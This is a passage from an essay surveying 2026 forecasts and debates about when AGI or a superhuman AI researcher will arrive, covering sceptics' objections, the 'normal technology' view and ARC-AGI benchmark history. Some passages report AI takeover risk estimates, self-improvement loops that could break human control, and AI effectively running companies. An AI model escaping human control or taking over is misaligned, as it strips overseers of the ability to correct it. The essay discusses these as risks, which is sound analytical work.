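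Nobody knows where on this line AGI lies. The group's nearest milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo had assumed this would require AI that completes three-year tasks 80% of the time. He cut the task length to one year because a new Claude model impressed him. If task length doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses", and that perhaps no finite task length corresponds to the milestone.

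They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Suppose AI currently multiplies their speed by u, the milestone requires a factor of U, and the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months. The wait in months is then

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central guesses are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. But he treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest credible value of u, and using that value moves the date to spring 2030. The authors' overall forecasts for the automated coder had median dates ranging from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland), and Lifland left a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

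In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved to a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update used several methods to estimate when this milestone would be reached.

| What they extrapolated | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
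|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up that comes with each point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up | February 2027 |

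The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures. Staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them. METR's result had surprised the forecasters, who took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and they are still unsure why the model was wrong. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had described, and they later raised that figure to 75%.

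### How far apart the forecasters are

Kokotajlo's group thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Its members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year instead of treating it as a possibility.

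Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in *We could be 12 months away from AIs* (2026), he told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that the mathematics results and METR's finding had changed Christiano's view. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months.

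These forecasts all appeared within two weeks of METR's report and draw on it. Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, also helped Patel with his essay. So many people changing their views in the same direction is therefore weaker evidence than if they had done so independently.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes the possibility seriously but thinks it unlikely. On November 27, he and Kokotajlo debated on Patel's podcast (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026) whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil put it at 10% to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

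Erdil doubts premise 3, that automating AI research would compress years of progress into one. This scenario is usually called a "software-only singularity". Computing power stays fixed, and real-world data roughly fixed, while better AI uses both more efficiently to make still better AI. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, and might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in this. Past progress doesn't show what research effort achieves when it grows alone, because computing power and data grew along with it.

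*AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast with Erdil and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, contains a related argument that very smart AI may be one part of a larger economic transition, just as extra horsepower was one part of the Industrial Revolution. Farming, transport, law and finance also had to change.

Kokotajlo told Erdil that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and current weaknesses, such as models needing huge amounts of data to learn, to "melt away relatively quickly". This assumes that automated researchers inside a data centre can fix those weaknesses without much new data from outside, and Erdil doubts something close to that.

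Even Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The two men agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that even the lower one is high enough to make a serious plan necessary.

### What the heads of the laboratories say

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, which would mean by about 2030. In June 2026 Amodei wrote of a "year or two" of further scaling, which points to an earlier date, but his claim was explicitly conditional and concerned what he calls "Powerful AI".

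In September he argued for going slower, calling exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that safety would benefit greatly if a slowdown provided "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". The "year or two" is the length of the delay he wants, and he did not say when he expects models to reach those levels.

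## The view that current methods lack something essential

Kokotajlo expects the weaknesses of today's AI to disappear soon after AI takes over AI research. Other researchers think some of those weaknesses come from the way developers build models, and that more computing power, data and practice of the same kind won't remove them. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about large language models (LLMs), cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

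Testers can fairly easily find out whether a model lacks an ability by giving it a task, but finding out whether current methods could ever supply that ability is much harder, because companies keep changing their methods and rarely publish them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it disappointing that outsiders know so little about how Astra works. When a new model gains an ability that sceptics thought out of reach, the sceptics can reply that the developer must have changed the method, and nobody outside the company can check.

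### Continual learning

One of Patel's objections, before he changed his mind, was that AI systems lacked continual learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also treats learning as central, proposing a goal for AI defined by what a system can learn to do. If current systems do lack continual learning, an agent will improve at a job only as far as it can write down what it has learned.

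Some evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The network was the same in both set-ups, so better memory around a model can make up for a good deal that the network does not retain. But ARC Prize's human testers got through about nine of these games in 90 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about skills that take a person months to acquire.

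### Learning from few examples

Training changes a network only slightly after each error, so it takes an enormous number of examples. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. He would expect it to be "much more compact than us" and to learn and reason better despite having read far less.

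One prediction of this view is that AI will need more practice than people at anything unfamiliar. ARC Prize, which also expected this, had about 500 members of the public play its games. Its baseline was the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The prediction has therefore failed for small games with fixed rules.

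Bach's own complaint still applies despite this result, because Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read before it played the games. The 99.9% run also cost $18,817, enough to pay for almost 1,500 human attempts at ARC Prize's basic rate of $12.78 a game.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of Goldfeder's paper, sees the comparison with people differently. In a talk reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than even the largest chatbot can learn from all the text on the internet. On that account, people take in a great deal of data through their eyes, and a teenager who learns to drive in a few hours is drawing on years of watching things move. LeCun's complaint is therefore mainly about the kind of data, while Bach's is about the amount.

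Some evidence suggests that cheaper methods exist, at least for puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain a puzzle's examples. It solved 13% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test, for $0.000035 each. The score is low, and the program started with pattern-matchers for basic concepts. It did better when combined with a neural network, and Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic methods.

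### World models

LeCun thinks language models lack an adequate world model, an internal model of how things work that a system can use to predict the result of an action before taking it. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs to build world models. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), so he has a financial as well as a reputational stake in the claim. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reports that in October he still expected the next breakthrough to come from systems that understand the physical world rather than from ever-larger language models.

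A Chinese account of the same talk, 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), gives more of LeCun's reasoning. He argues that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because they consist of predictable sequences, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, although any teenager can learn to drive. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) describes the design AMI Labs uses, called Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. This design trains a network to predict an abstract summary of what comes next, so the network does not have to guess how every leaf on a tree will move.

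According to a Korean report, 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun said in Seoul that current AI replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. AI has advanced most in these fields, but because he exempts them, this year's mathematical proofs are not evidence against his view. Robots would be better evidence, since he says they should be able to do things nobody trained them to do.

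Marcus also thinks AI needs world models, but he wants symbolic ones, which represent objects and rules explicitly, much as a computer program does. A system with such a model can look up where an object is and work out what a rule implies, whereas a system that has only learned associations may give an answer that sounds right but is wrong.

ARC Prize found Astra building something like this. In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make, in order. In a further test that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to get through a maze and added rules for combat and moving patrols. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what happened.

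Marcus, who had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He deserves some credit, since explicit models evidently help. But the finding also counts against the view that a large language model could not produce them, unless OpenAI built in special machinery to do so. It is also unclear how much the shorthand contributes, because ARC Prize could read Astra's notes but not the reasoning that the software preserved in the near-perfect runs. The finding hardly affects LeCun's objection, because the games are deterministic and so are among the predictable sequences that he already concedes.

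### Reliability in unfamiliar cases

Marcus added that nobody knows how robust Astra's new ability is, and called that "THE key question". He has long complained that neural networks do well on problems resembling their training data and fail erratically on others. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus wrote that users were posting ridiculous errors it had made within hours, and that he would have been impressed if a week had passed without any.

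Marcus's favourite example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he recalls a 2025 Apple paper in which models solved small versions of the puzzle but failed completely on larger ones. He takes this as a sign of a basic weakness in language models.

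A model that fails the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with many disks may still know the method, because n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves and small slips add up. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. It will finish three disks (7 moves) about 99% of the time, ten disks (1,023 moves) about 36% of the time, and twelve disks (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time, which would look like a collapse. Whether a model fails from slips or from not knowing the method may not matter much to someone relying on it, but it matters for forecasting, because developers can reduce a slip rate gradually or have the model write a short program that makes no slips.

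Astra is more reliable overall than its predecessor but still not very reliable. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that its hallucination rate on one knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%. Marcus also expected trouble with open-ended tasks, and Astra did lose ground on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work.

### Originality

Goertzel thinks language models mostly recombine their training data. He has been using Astra, and he told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and still lacks a creative spark. If he is right, AI will answer the questions people give it but seldom come up with good new ones.

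Besides its results on prime numbers, Astra solved two of 68 open problems in a benchmark drawn from the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, with computer-checked proofs. Pixel Magazine puts the cost at up to $300 an attempt, plus more than $220,000 for extra runs that did not count towards the score. Perhaps much of this success came from persistence, but so does a lot of human discovery. As with the prime-number results, though, people had posed the questions.

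### Chollet's change of forecast

Chollet has changed his forecast more openly than the others. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing everyone into language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quoted the remark again this October, but it is a poor guide to what he thinks now. He complained at the time that models improved in their weak areas because people kept patching them with new examples. He wanted to combine neural networks with program synthesis, in which a system writes a small program for each new problem. In 2025, in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he still argued that the pursuit of scale had blurred the distinction between memorized skill and general intelligence.

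Pixel Magazine reports that after Astra's results he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, but it gives neither the old date nor the new one. That reaction would be natural, since a model that writes itself a compact set of rules for each new game is doing something close to what he had asked for. In a post he reviewed, ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization", but his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

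### Do sceptics keep moving the line?

People who believe AGI is near often complain that sceptics name something AI cannot do, watch AI do it, and then name something else. The complaint has some historical basis. Musser notes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, from chess to chatbots. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander made the same charge against Marcus, observing that most of the flaws Marcus had listed quickly disappeared in later models.

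Marcus replied that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but that the underlying problem remained. That reply is reasonable if the examples were only symptoms of the problem. But it needs a test, because otherwise no improvement could count against it. One test is to write new examples of the same kind after each model comes out. If developers have only patched the published failures, models will fail the new examples as often as before.

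Chollet has a better defence, because ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It did not change that standard afterwards. It has also admitted that it was wrong to expect people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems. A commenter in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* had predicted that when models did well on the test, Chollet would accuse the companies of gaming it and release a harder one. ARC Prize is planning its next benchmark, but Chollet responded to the scores by shortening his forecast.

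In 2025 a sceptic wrote in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* that failing the test proved a system was not AGI, but passing it would not prove that it was. This is logically sound, but it lets sceptics dismiss any success on the test, so anyone who argues this way should also say which results would change their mind. Marcus has partly done this by betting on ten specific tasks, and as of September he knew of no AI that had managed any of them.

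His claims about symbols are more open to criticism. He took the failure of language models at the Tower of Hanoi as support for his theory, and then took Astra's success as support too, because the model had used symbols. Both interpretations could be right, but if he counts both failure and success in the theory's favor, he needs to say what result would count against it.

### Can tools, memory or training fill the gap?

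Another reply to the sceptics is that other parts of a system can supply what the model lacks. Agüera y Arcas points out to Musser that language models can call on other software where they are weak. According to Marcus's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever attributed the flaws to imperfect network design and too little data and computing power.

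Marcus readily accepts the point about tools, because a model that runs code is using symbols, and he has long favoured such hybrids. His disagreement with Agüera y Arcas is then about who deserves the credit, and has little bearing on when AGI will arrive. But tools help only after someone has put a problem into a form that software can handle, which is the difficult part of much ordinary work.

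More training can produce a high score without a general ability. Companies can try to guess every task a test might contain and train on all of them, a tactic that the forum thread, reposting a Fast Company article, calls "preemptive brute forcing". Top scores on ARC-AGI-2 reached 40% to 50% by December 2025 through this tactic. If the real world kept producing tasks that nobody had guessed, such training would always leave gaps. Supporters of scaling can answer that training on enough different tasks teaches a model how to handle new ones. Astra's efficiency in unfamiliar games supports their view, though the evidence would be stronger if the games were less alike in form.

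### What would refute each version

Most versions of the view make predictions that somebody could check.

| Version | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Models cannot gain lasting skills after training | An agent, with its network unchanged, improves over several months in a job as much as a new employee does |
| AI needs more practice than people at unfamiliar tasks | Already refuted for ARC Prize's games; elsewhere, AI would have to match people's speed of learning in messy settings such as a new workplace |
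| Language models cannot handle the physical world (LeCun) | A robot controlled by a language model does chores it never trained for, in a house it has never seen |
| Models are unreliable outside their training data (Marcus) | On new kinds of problem written after a model's release, it makes serious errors no more often than competent people |
| AI cannot originate (Goertzel) | AI, without a human prompt pointing the way, poses questions that specialists then choose to work on |

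A test of LeCun's version would also require him and his critics to agree in advance on what counts as a language model. Otherwise, if developers trained a language model on huge amounts of video and it then ran a robot well, he could say that they had built a world model. Marcus's claim that intelligence *requires* symbols is even harder to test. Disproving it would take a capable system with no explicit symbols in its notes, tools or network, and outsiders cannot inspect the leading models closely enough to tell whether any of them qualifies.

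Bach's complaint is better read as a standard for efficiency than as a prediction. A machine that read the whole internet and then did every job well would not prove him wrong, because he could still call its method inefficient. No observation could settle the claim that AI lacks "real" intelligence or a creative spark if the person making it cannot name anything AI will fail to do as a result.

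## The view that AGI is the wrong thing to look for

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and his co-author Sayash Kapoor do not think the arrival of AGI would be a great event, though people who disagree about its timing usually do. They expect AI to transform society, but they think no laboratory result will transform it suddenly, because the effects depend on how people and institutions adopt the technology. Other critics, such as the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, object to the concept of AGI itself. They consider it too vague to guide science and think it is too easily used to shut down debate.

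### From capability to effect

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" is misleading, since their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet. They mean that AI can remain a tool under people's control and that its largest effects will take decades, as those of electricity and the internet did.

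The essay distinguishes four stages, and Narayanan's slides for the World Bank suggest a way to measure each. In medicine, the stages can be far apart.

| Stage | What happens | An example from medicine | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers make AI more capable | A model becomes good at proposing new drugs | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Companies build products with it | A drug company uses the model and takes its best candidate to trial | Studies of how much the product helps people at work |
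| Adoption | People and organizations decide to use the products | Regulators approve the drug and some doctors prescribe it | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organizations change to suit it | Hospitals reorganize care around the new treatments, and patients live longer | Economic indicators |

An AI laboratory controls only the first stage. If a model proposed a perfect cancer drug tomorrow, the drug would cure nobody until people had tested, approved and prescribed it. Clinical trials take 10 to 15 years, according to *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan's July keynote at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

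The historical evidence is mostly about electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little until their owners rearranged them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because a company cannot put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to learn from their crashes. Also, much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each company.

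### Why they don't count AGI as a milestone

Two weeks later, Narayanan and Kapoor applied this reasoning to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The atomic bomb was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither property. They think businesses and governments should do nothing differently if a company declares that it has built AGI, whatever definition it uses.

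They object in particular to OpenAI's economic definition, because whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work depends on the world as well as on the system. An AI cannot outperform medical researchers, they argue, unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which society shouldn't and won't do. This example is weaker than it looks, because human researchers need permission for their experiments too, and an AI that did everything except get permission would have done nearly all of the job. Their other objection is stronger. When AI makes a task cheap, the task loses value and people move on to other work, so the work an AI must do to meet the definition keeps changing.

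Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. Capability is what a system can do, such as prove a theorem. Power is its ability to change things around it, for instance by ordering materials or directing experiments, and it depends on what people allow. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep withholding power however capable AI becomes, with help from regulation and from companies' reluctance to deploy systems they can't supervise.

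By the time of his ICML keynote, Narayanan had divided AGI and related ideas into four developments: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies any of the others. He agreed that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better.

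One thing that holds them back is a lack of reliability. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time. It might do the same 70% of tasks correctly on every attempt, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it close to useless without supervision. Narayanan's team found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined distinguished between these cases, so it measured consistency and other aspects of reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

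That finding is useful, but it fits badly with his conclusion. Narayanan lists reliability among the barriers that nobody will remove in a laboratory, yet reliability is partly a property of the model, so developers can work on it there. Clinical trials, laws and hospital routines are much better examples of limits outside the model.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organization to study these limits, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the wish to keep existing institutions as they are. Their treatment of medicine has changed accordingly. They had used slow trials mainly to explain why AI's benefits would take so long, but now they treat them as "only the *starting point*" and ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators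 should change.

This position is more practical, but it makes the forecast of "decades" less certain. Covid-19 vaccines went from design to public use in under a year because governments wanted them badly. If institutions can move that fast when the reward is large, the delay's length depends partly on how impressive AI becomes.

### The exception for recursive self-improvement

*AGI is not a milestone* accepted that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might have some sudden effects, and it recommended early warning systems. Narayanan and Kapoor were more confident in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), where they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began improving itself, because many of the limits on AI's power are outside the technology and better technical design would not remove them.

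Narayanan has since made more allowance for the exception. In July he said the framework was correct "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement made AI's future effects unlike its past ones. In September he wrote that human control could break down under "full" self-improvement, a closed loop with no people in it. He called this a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the computing power used in training. He still holds that no such event would put everyone out of work at once.

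This concedes a good deal, because full self-improvement would happen in a laboratory and governments would have to act on it, the opposite of what he and Kapoor had said about AGI. They can reply that self-improvement is different from AGI, but that does little to answer Patel, whose argument depends on automating AI research and hardly at all on the word "AGI". They would still disagree with Patel about whether full self-improvement will come soon and how much the outside limits would slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it is close, partly because in their tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

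### AGI as a goal for science

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 others, argues against making AGI the goal of AI research, mainly because the term is vague. The paper lists eight things that researchers have meant by "generality", including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it handles, and its performance on material unlike its training data. If someone presents a method as a step towards AGI without saying which of these it improves, no experiment can show the claim to be wrong.

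The paper also argues that definitions of AGI conceal choices about what is worth building. According to press reports it cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a good aim for a field of science, but calling it "AGI" makes the choice sound technical. Pursuing a single aim is also risky, because other approaches may be neglected. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades while other methods were in fashion, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues fear that this could happen again. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen with help from the people affected.

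They take seriously the reply that better definitions, such as the grid by Morris and colleagues, could solve these problems, and they admit they can't rule it out. They answer that people want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which they oppose doing, and that no careful definition will rid the word of its utopian and dystopian associations. This is a good argument against organizing a field around AGI, but a weaker one against using the term for a machine once somebody has built one.

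### AGI as a political argument

The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate. He argued that people are not set up to solve climate change together, so the world should build more data centres and let AGI solve it. Since the promised benefit has no upper limit and no date, this reasoning can justify almost any harm or expense. The institute adds that such promises change who counts as an expert. Nurses know a great deal about how AI would affect patients, but their knowledge seems irrelevant to someone who expects machines to take over everything soon.

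Critics now make the same arguments about superintelligence. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, replied that such terms direct public concern and lawmaking towards the wrong things. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only the people building it can keep everyone safe. These critics may also disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor. Watters (2026), for example, also rejects their label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education.

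Part of the AI Now Institute's case is out of date. The institute described the models of the time as shallow and endorsed the claim that AI can only remix what people have already made, which this year's mathematical proofs contradict. But Schmidt's argument would be bad even if AGI arrived next year, because a capable machine would not supply the international cooperation needed to cut emissions.

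### Could AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

The blogger theahura (2026) gives the most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If so, AI can also do the work of adoption, such as connecting itself to a hospital's old software, writing the training manuals and redesigning the factory. It could also learn the unwritten parts of a job if companies paid enough people to record themselves doing it. Workers could not move to new tasks, as they did after earlier inventions, because AI would learn those too.

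Whether AI can do everything matters because any work left to people limits how much faster a job can go. If people still do a share *s* of a job at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly, the job goes 1/*s* times as fast. Narayanan estimates that writing code was only about a third of software engineers' work, so instant code would make the whole job 1.5 times as fast. If people did 10% of the work, the job would go 10 times as fast, and if they did 1%, 100 times. If they did none, the limit would disappear. Experience with AI that does most of a job is therefore a poor guide to AI that does all of it. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* draws on work by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones to make the same point about economic growth, that automating most tasks is very different from automating all of them.

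But only some bottlenecks consist of human work. AI could design a better drug trial, recruit the patients and write up the results overnight. It could not find out in a week whether patients survive for five years, though it might find an early sign that predicts survival. Someone would also still have to give permission. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that many barriers will be harder for more capable AI to overcome than people assume.

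Narayanan's argument is weakest on permission. When people suggest that AI might run companies, he answers that this would be a dystopia whether or not the AI behaved well, and that good policy can prevent it. Perhaps it can, but he is relying on people to choose that, and competition would push some of them to choose otherwise. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that he has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. A person would remain formally in charge, but it is hard to see what would slow such a company down.

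The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he argues that their best arguments concern only the speed and scale of the change. A transformation that took 20 years instead of two would still be enormous.

### Can a vague concept be useful?

Many useful concepts are imprecise. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but not about whether it happened. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves mention privacy, whose meaning people have always disputed, and accept that the disagreement can be healthy. A machine that could do nearly any mental job would change the world even if people disagreed about what to call it. Companies find the idea profitable, but that isn't evidence against such a machine.

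Still, lawmakers protect privacy through specific rules, such as who may read a medical record, and AI forecasts have been getting more specific too. Kokotajlo's group now predicts an "automated coder" and a "superhuman AI researcher", and defines each separately. The critics have largely won the argument that forecasts need to be specific.

### What evidence would change minds

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological, which makes it hard to refute. But in their original essay they predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and both predictions can be tested. It would be stronger evidence against them if AI went from first product to routine use in a hospital system within two years and did most of the reorganizing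 itself. If the same happened in several industries, their forecast that such change will take decades would be wrong.

Opponents of this view should change their minds if AI matches experts at every kind of desk work but courts, factories and drug regulators keep working at their old pace for the next five years or so. Today's economic figures can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect AI to have modest effects for as long as it still needs people for part of each job.

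Researchers could test the charge that AGI is a vague term by checking whether its rival definitions agree in practice. If tests of economic value, learning efficiency and human mental abilities all ranked new systems in the same order, and that order predicted success in jobs the tests didn't cover, "general ability" would refer to something real. Astra's results give the critics some support, because it scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but lost ground on a test of professional work. The AI Now Institute's political complaint is about how people use the term, so no test of a machine could answer it. Politicians and executives could answer it by attaching dates and checkable promises to their claims about what AGI will do.

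## Do high test scores show general ability?

Astra's uneven results on ARC-AGI-3 and professional work mean that at least one of those tests is a poor guide to its general ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its makers hope that success on those tasks will carry over to others. That hope fails if developers have prepared the system for the test, or if the tasks are unlike the work people want done. The ARC-AGI series is a good case study because ARC Prize designed it to defeat preparation, tried the tasks on ordinary people, and publishes scores under more than one set of test conditions.

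### How long each version lasted

Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

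ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that language models' scores on the ARC-AGI test rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when given 172 times as much computing power.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder, often with several steps. People need about 30 seconds for a task in the first version and five minutes for one in the second, according to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). (An earlier ARC Prize paper, quoted in the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, puts the second figure at 2.7 minutes.) *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents a task. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had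 reached 89.2%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. The best frontier model scored 0.5% at launch. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and Astra 99.9% in September.

| Version | What the test-taker does | How ARC Prize checked it on people | When a frontier model passed 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infers a rule from a few pairs of grids | Ten people tried each public evaluation task, and at least one of them solved 99% of the tasks | After about five years |
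| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with rules that take several steps | More than 400 untrained people took part, and at least two solved each task within two attempts | Within 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learns to play an unfamiliar game without instructions | About ten people tried each game, and at least two finished it | After just over five months |

The shrinking times could mean that AI is getting better at unfamiliar problems, or that companies now start working on each new ARC test as soon as it appears. In the third case, a change in how ARC Prize ran the test also caused part of the rise.

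### A game and its score

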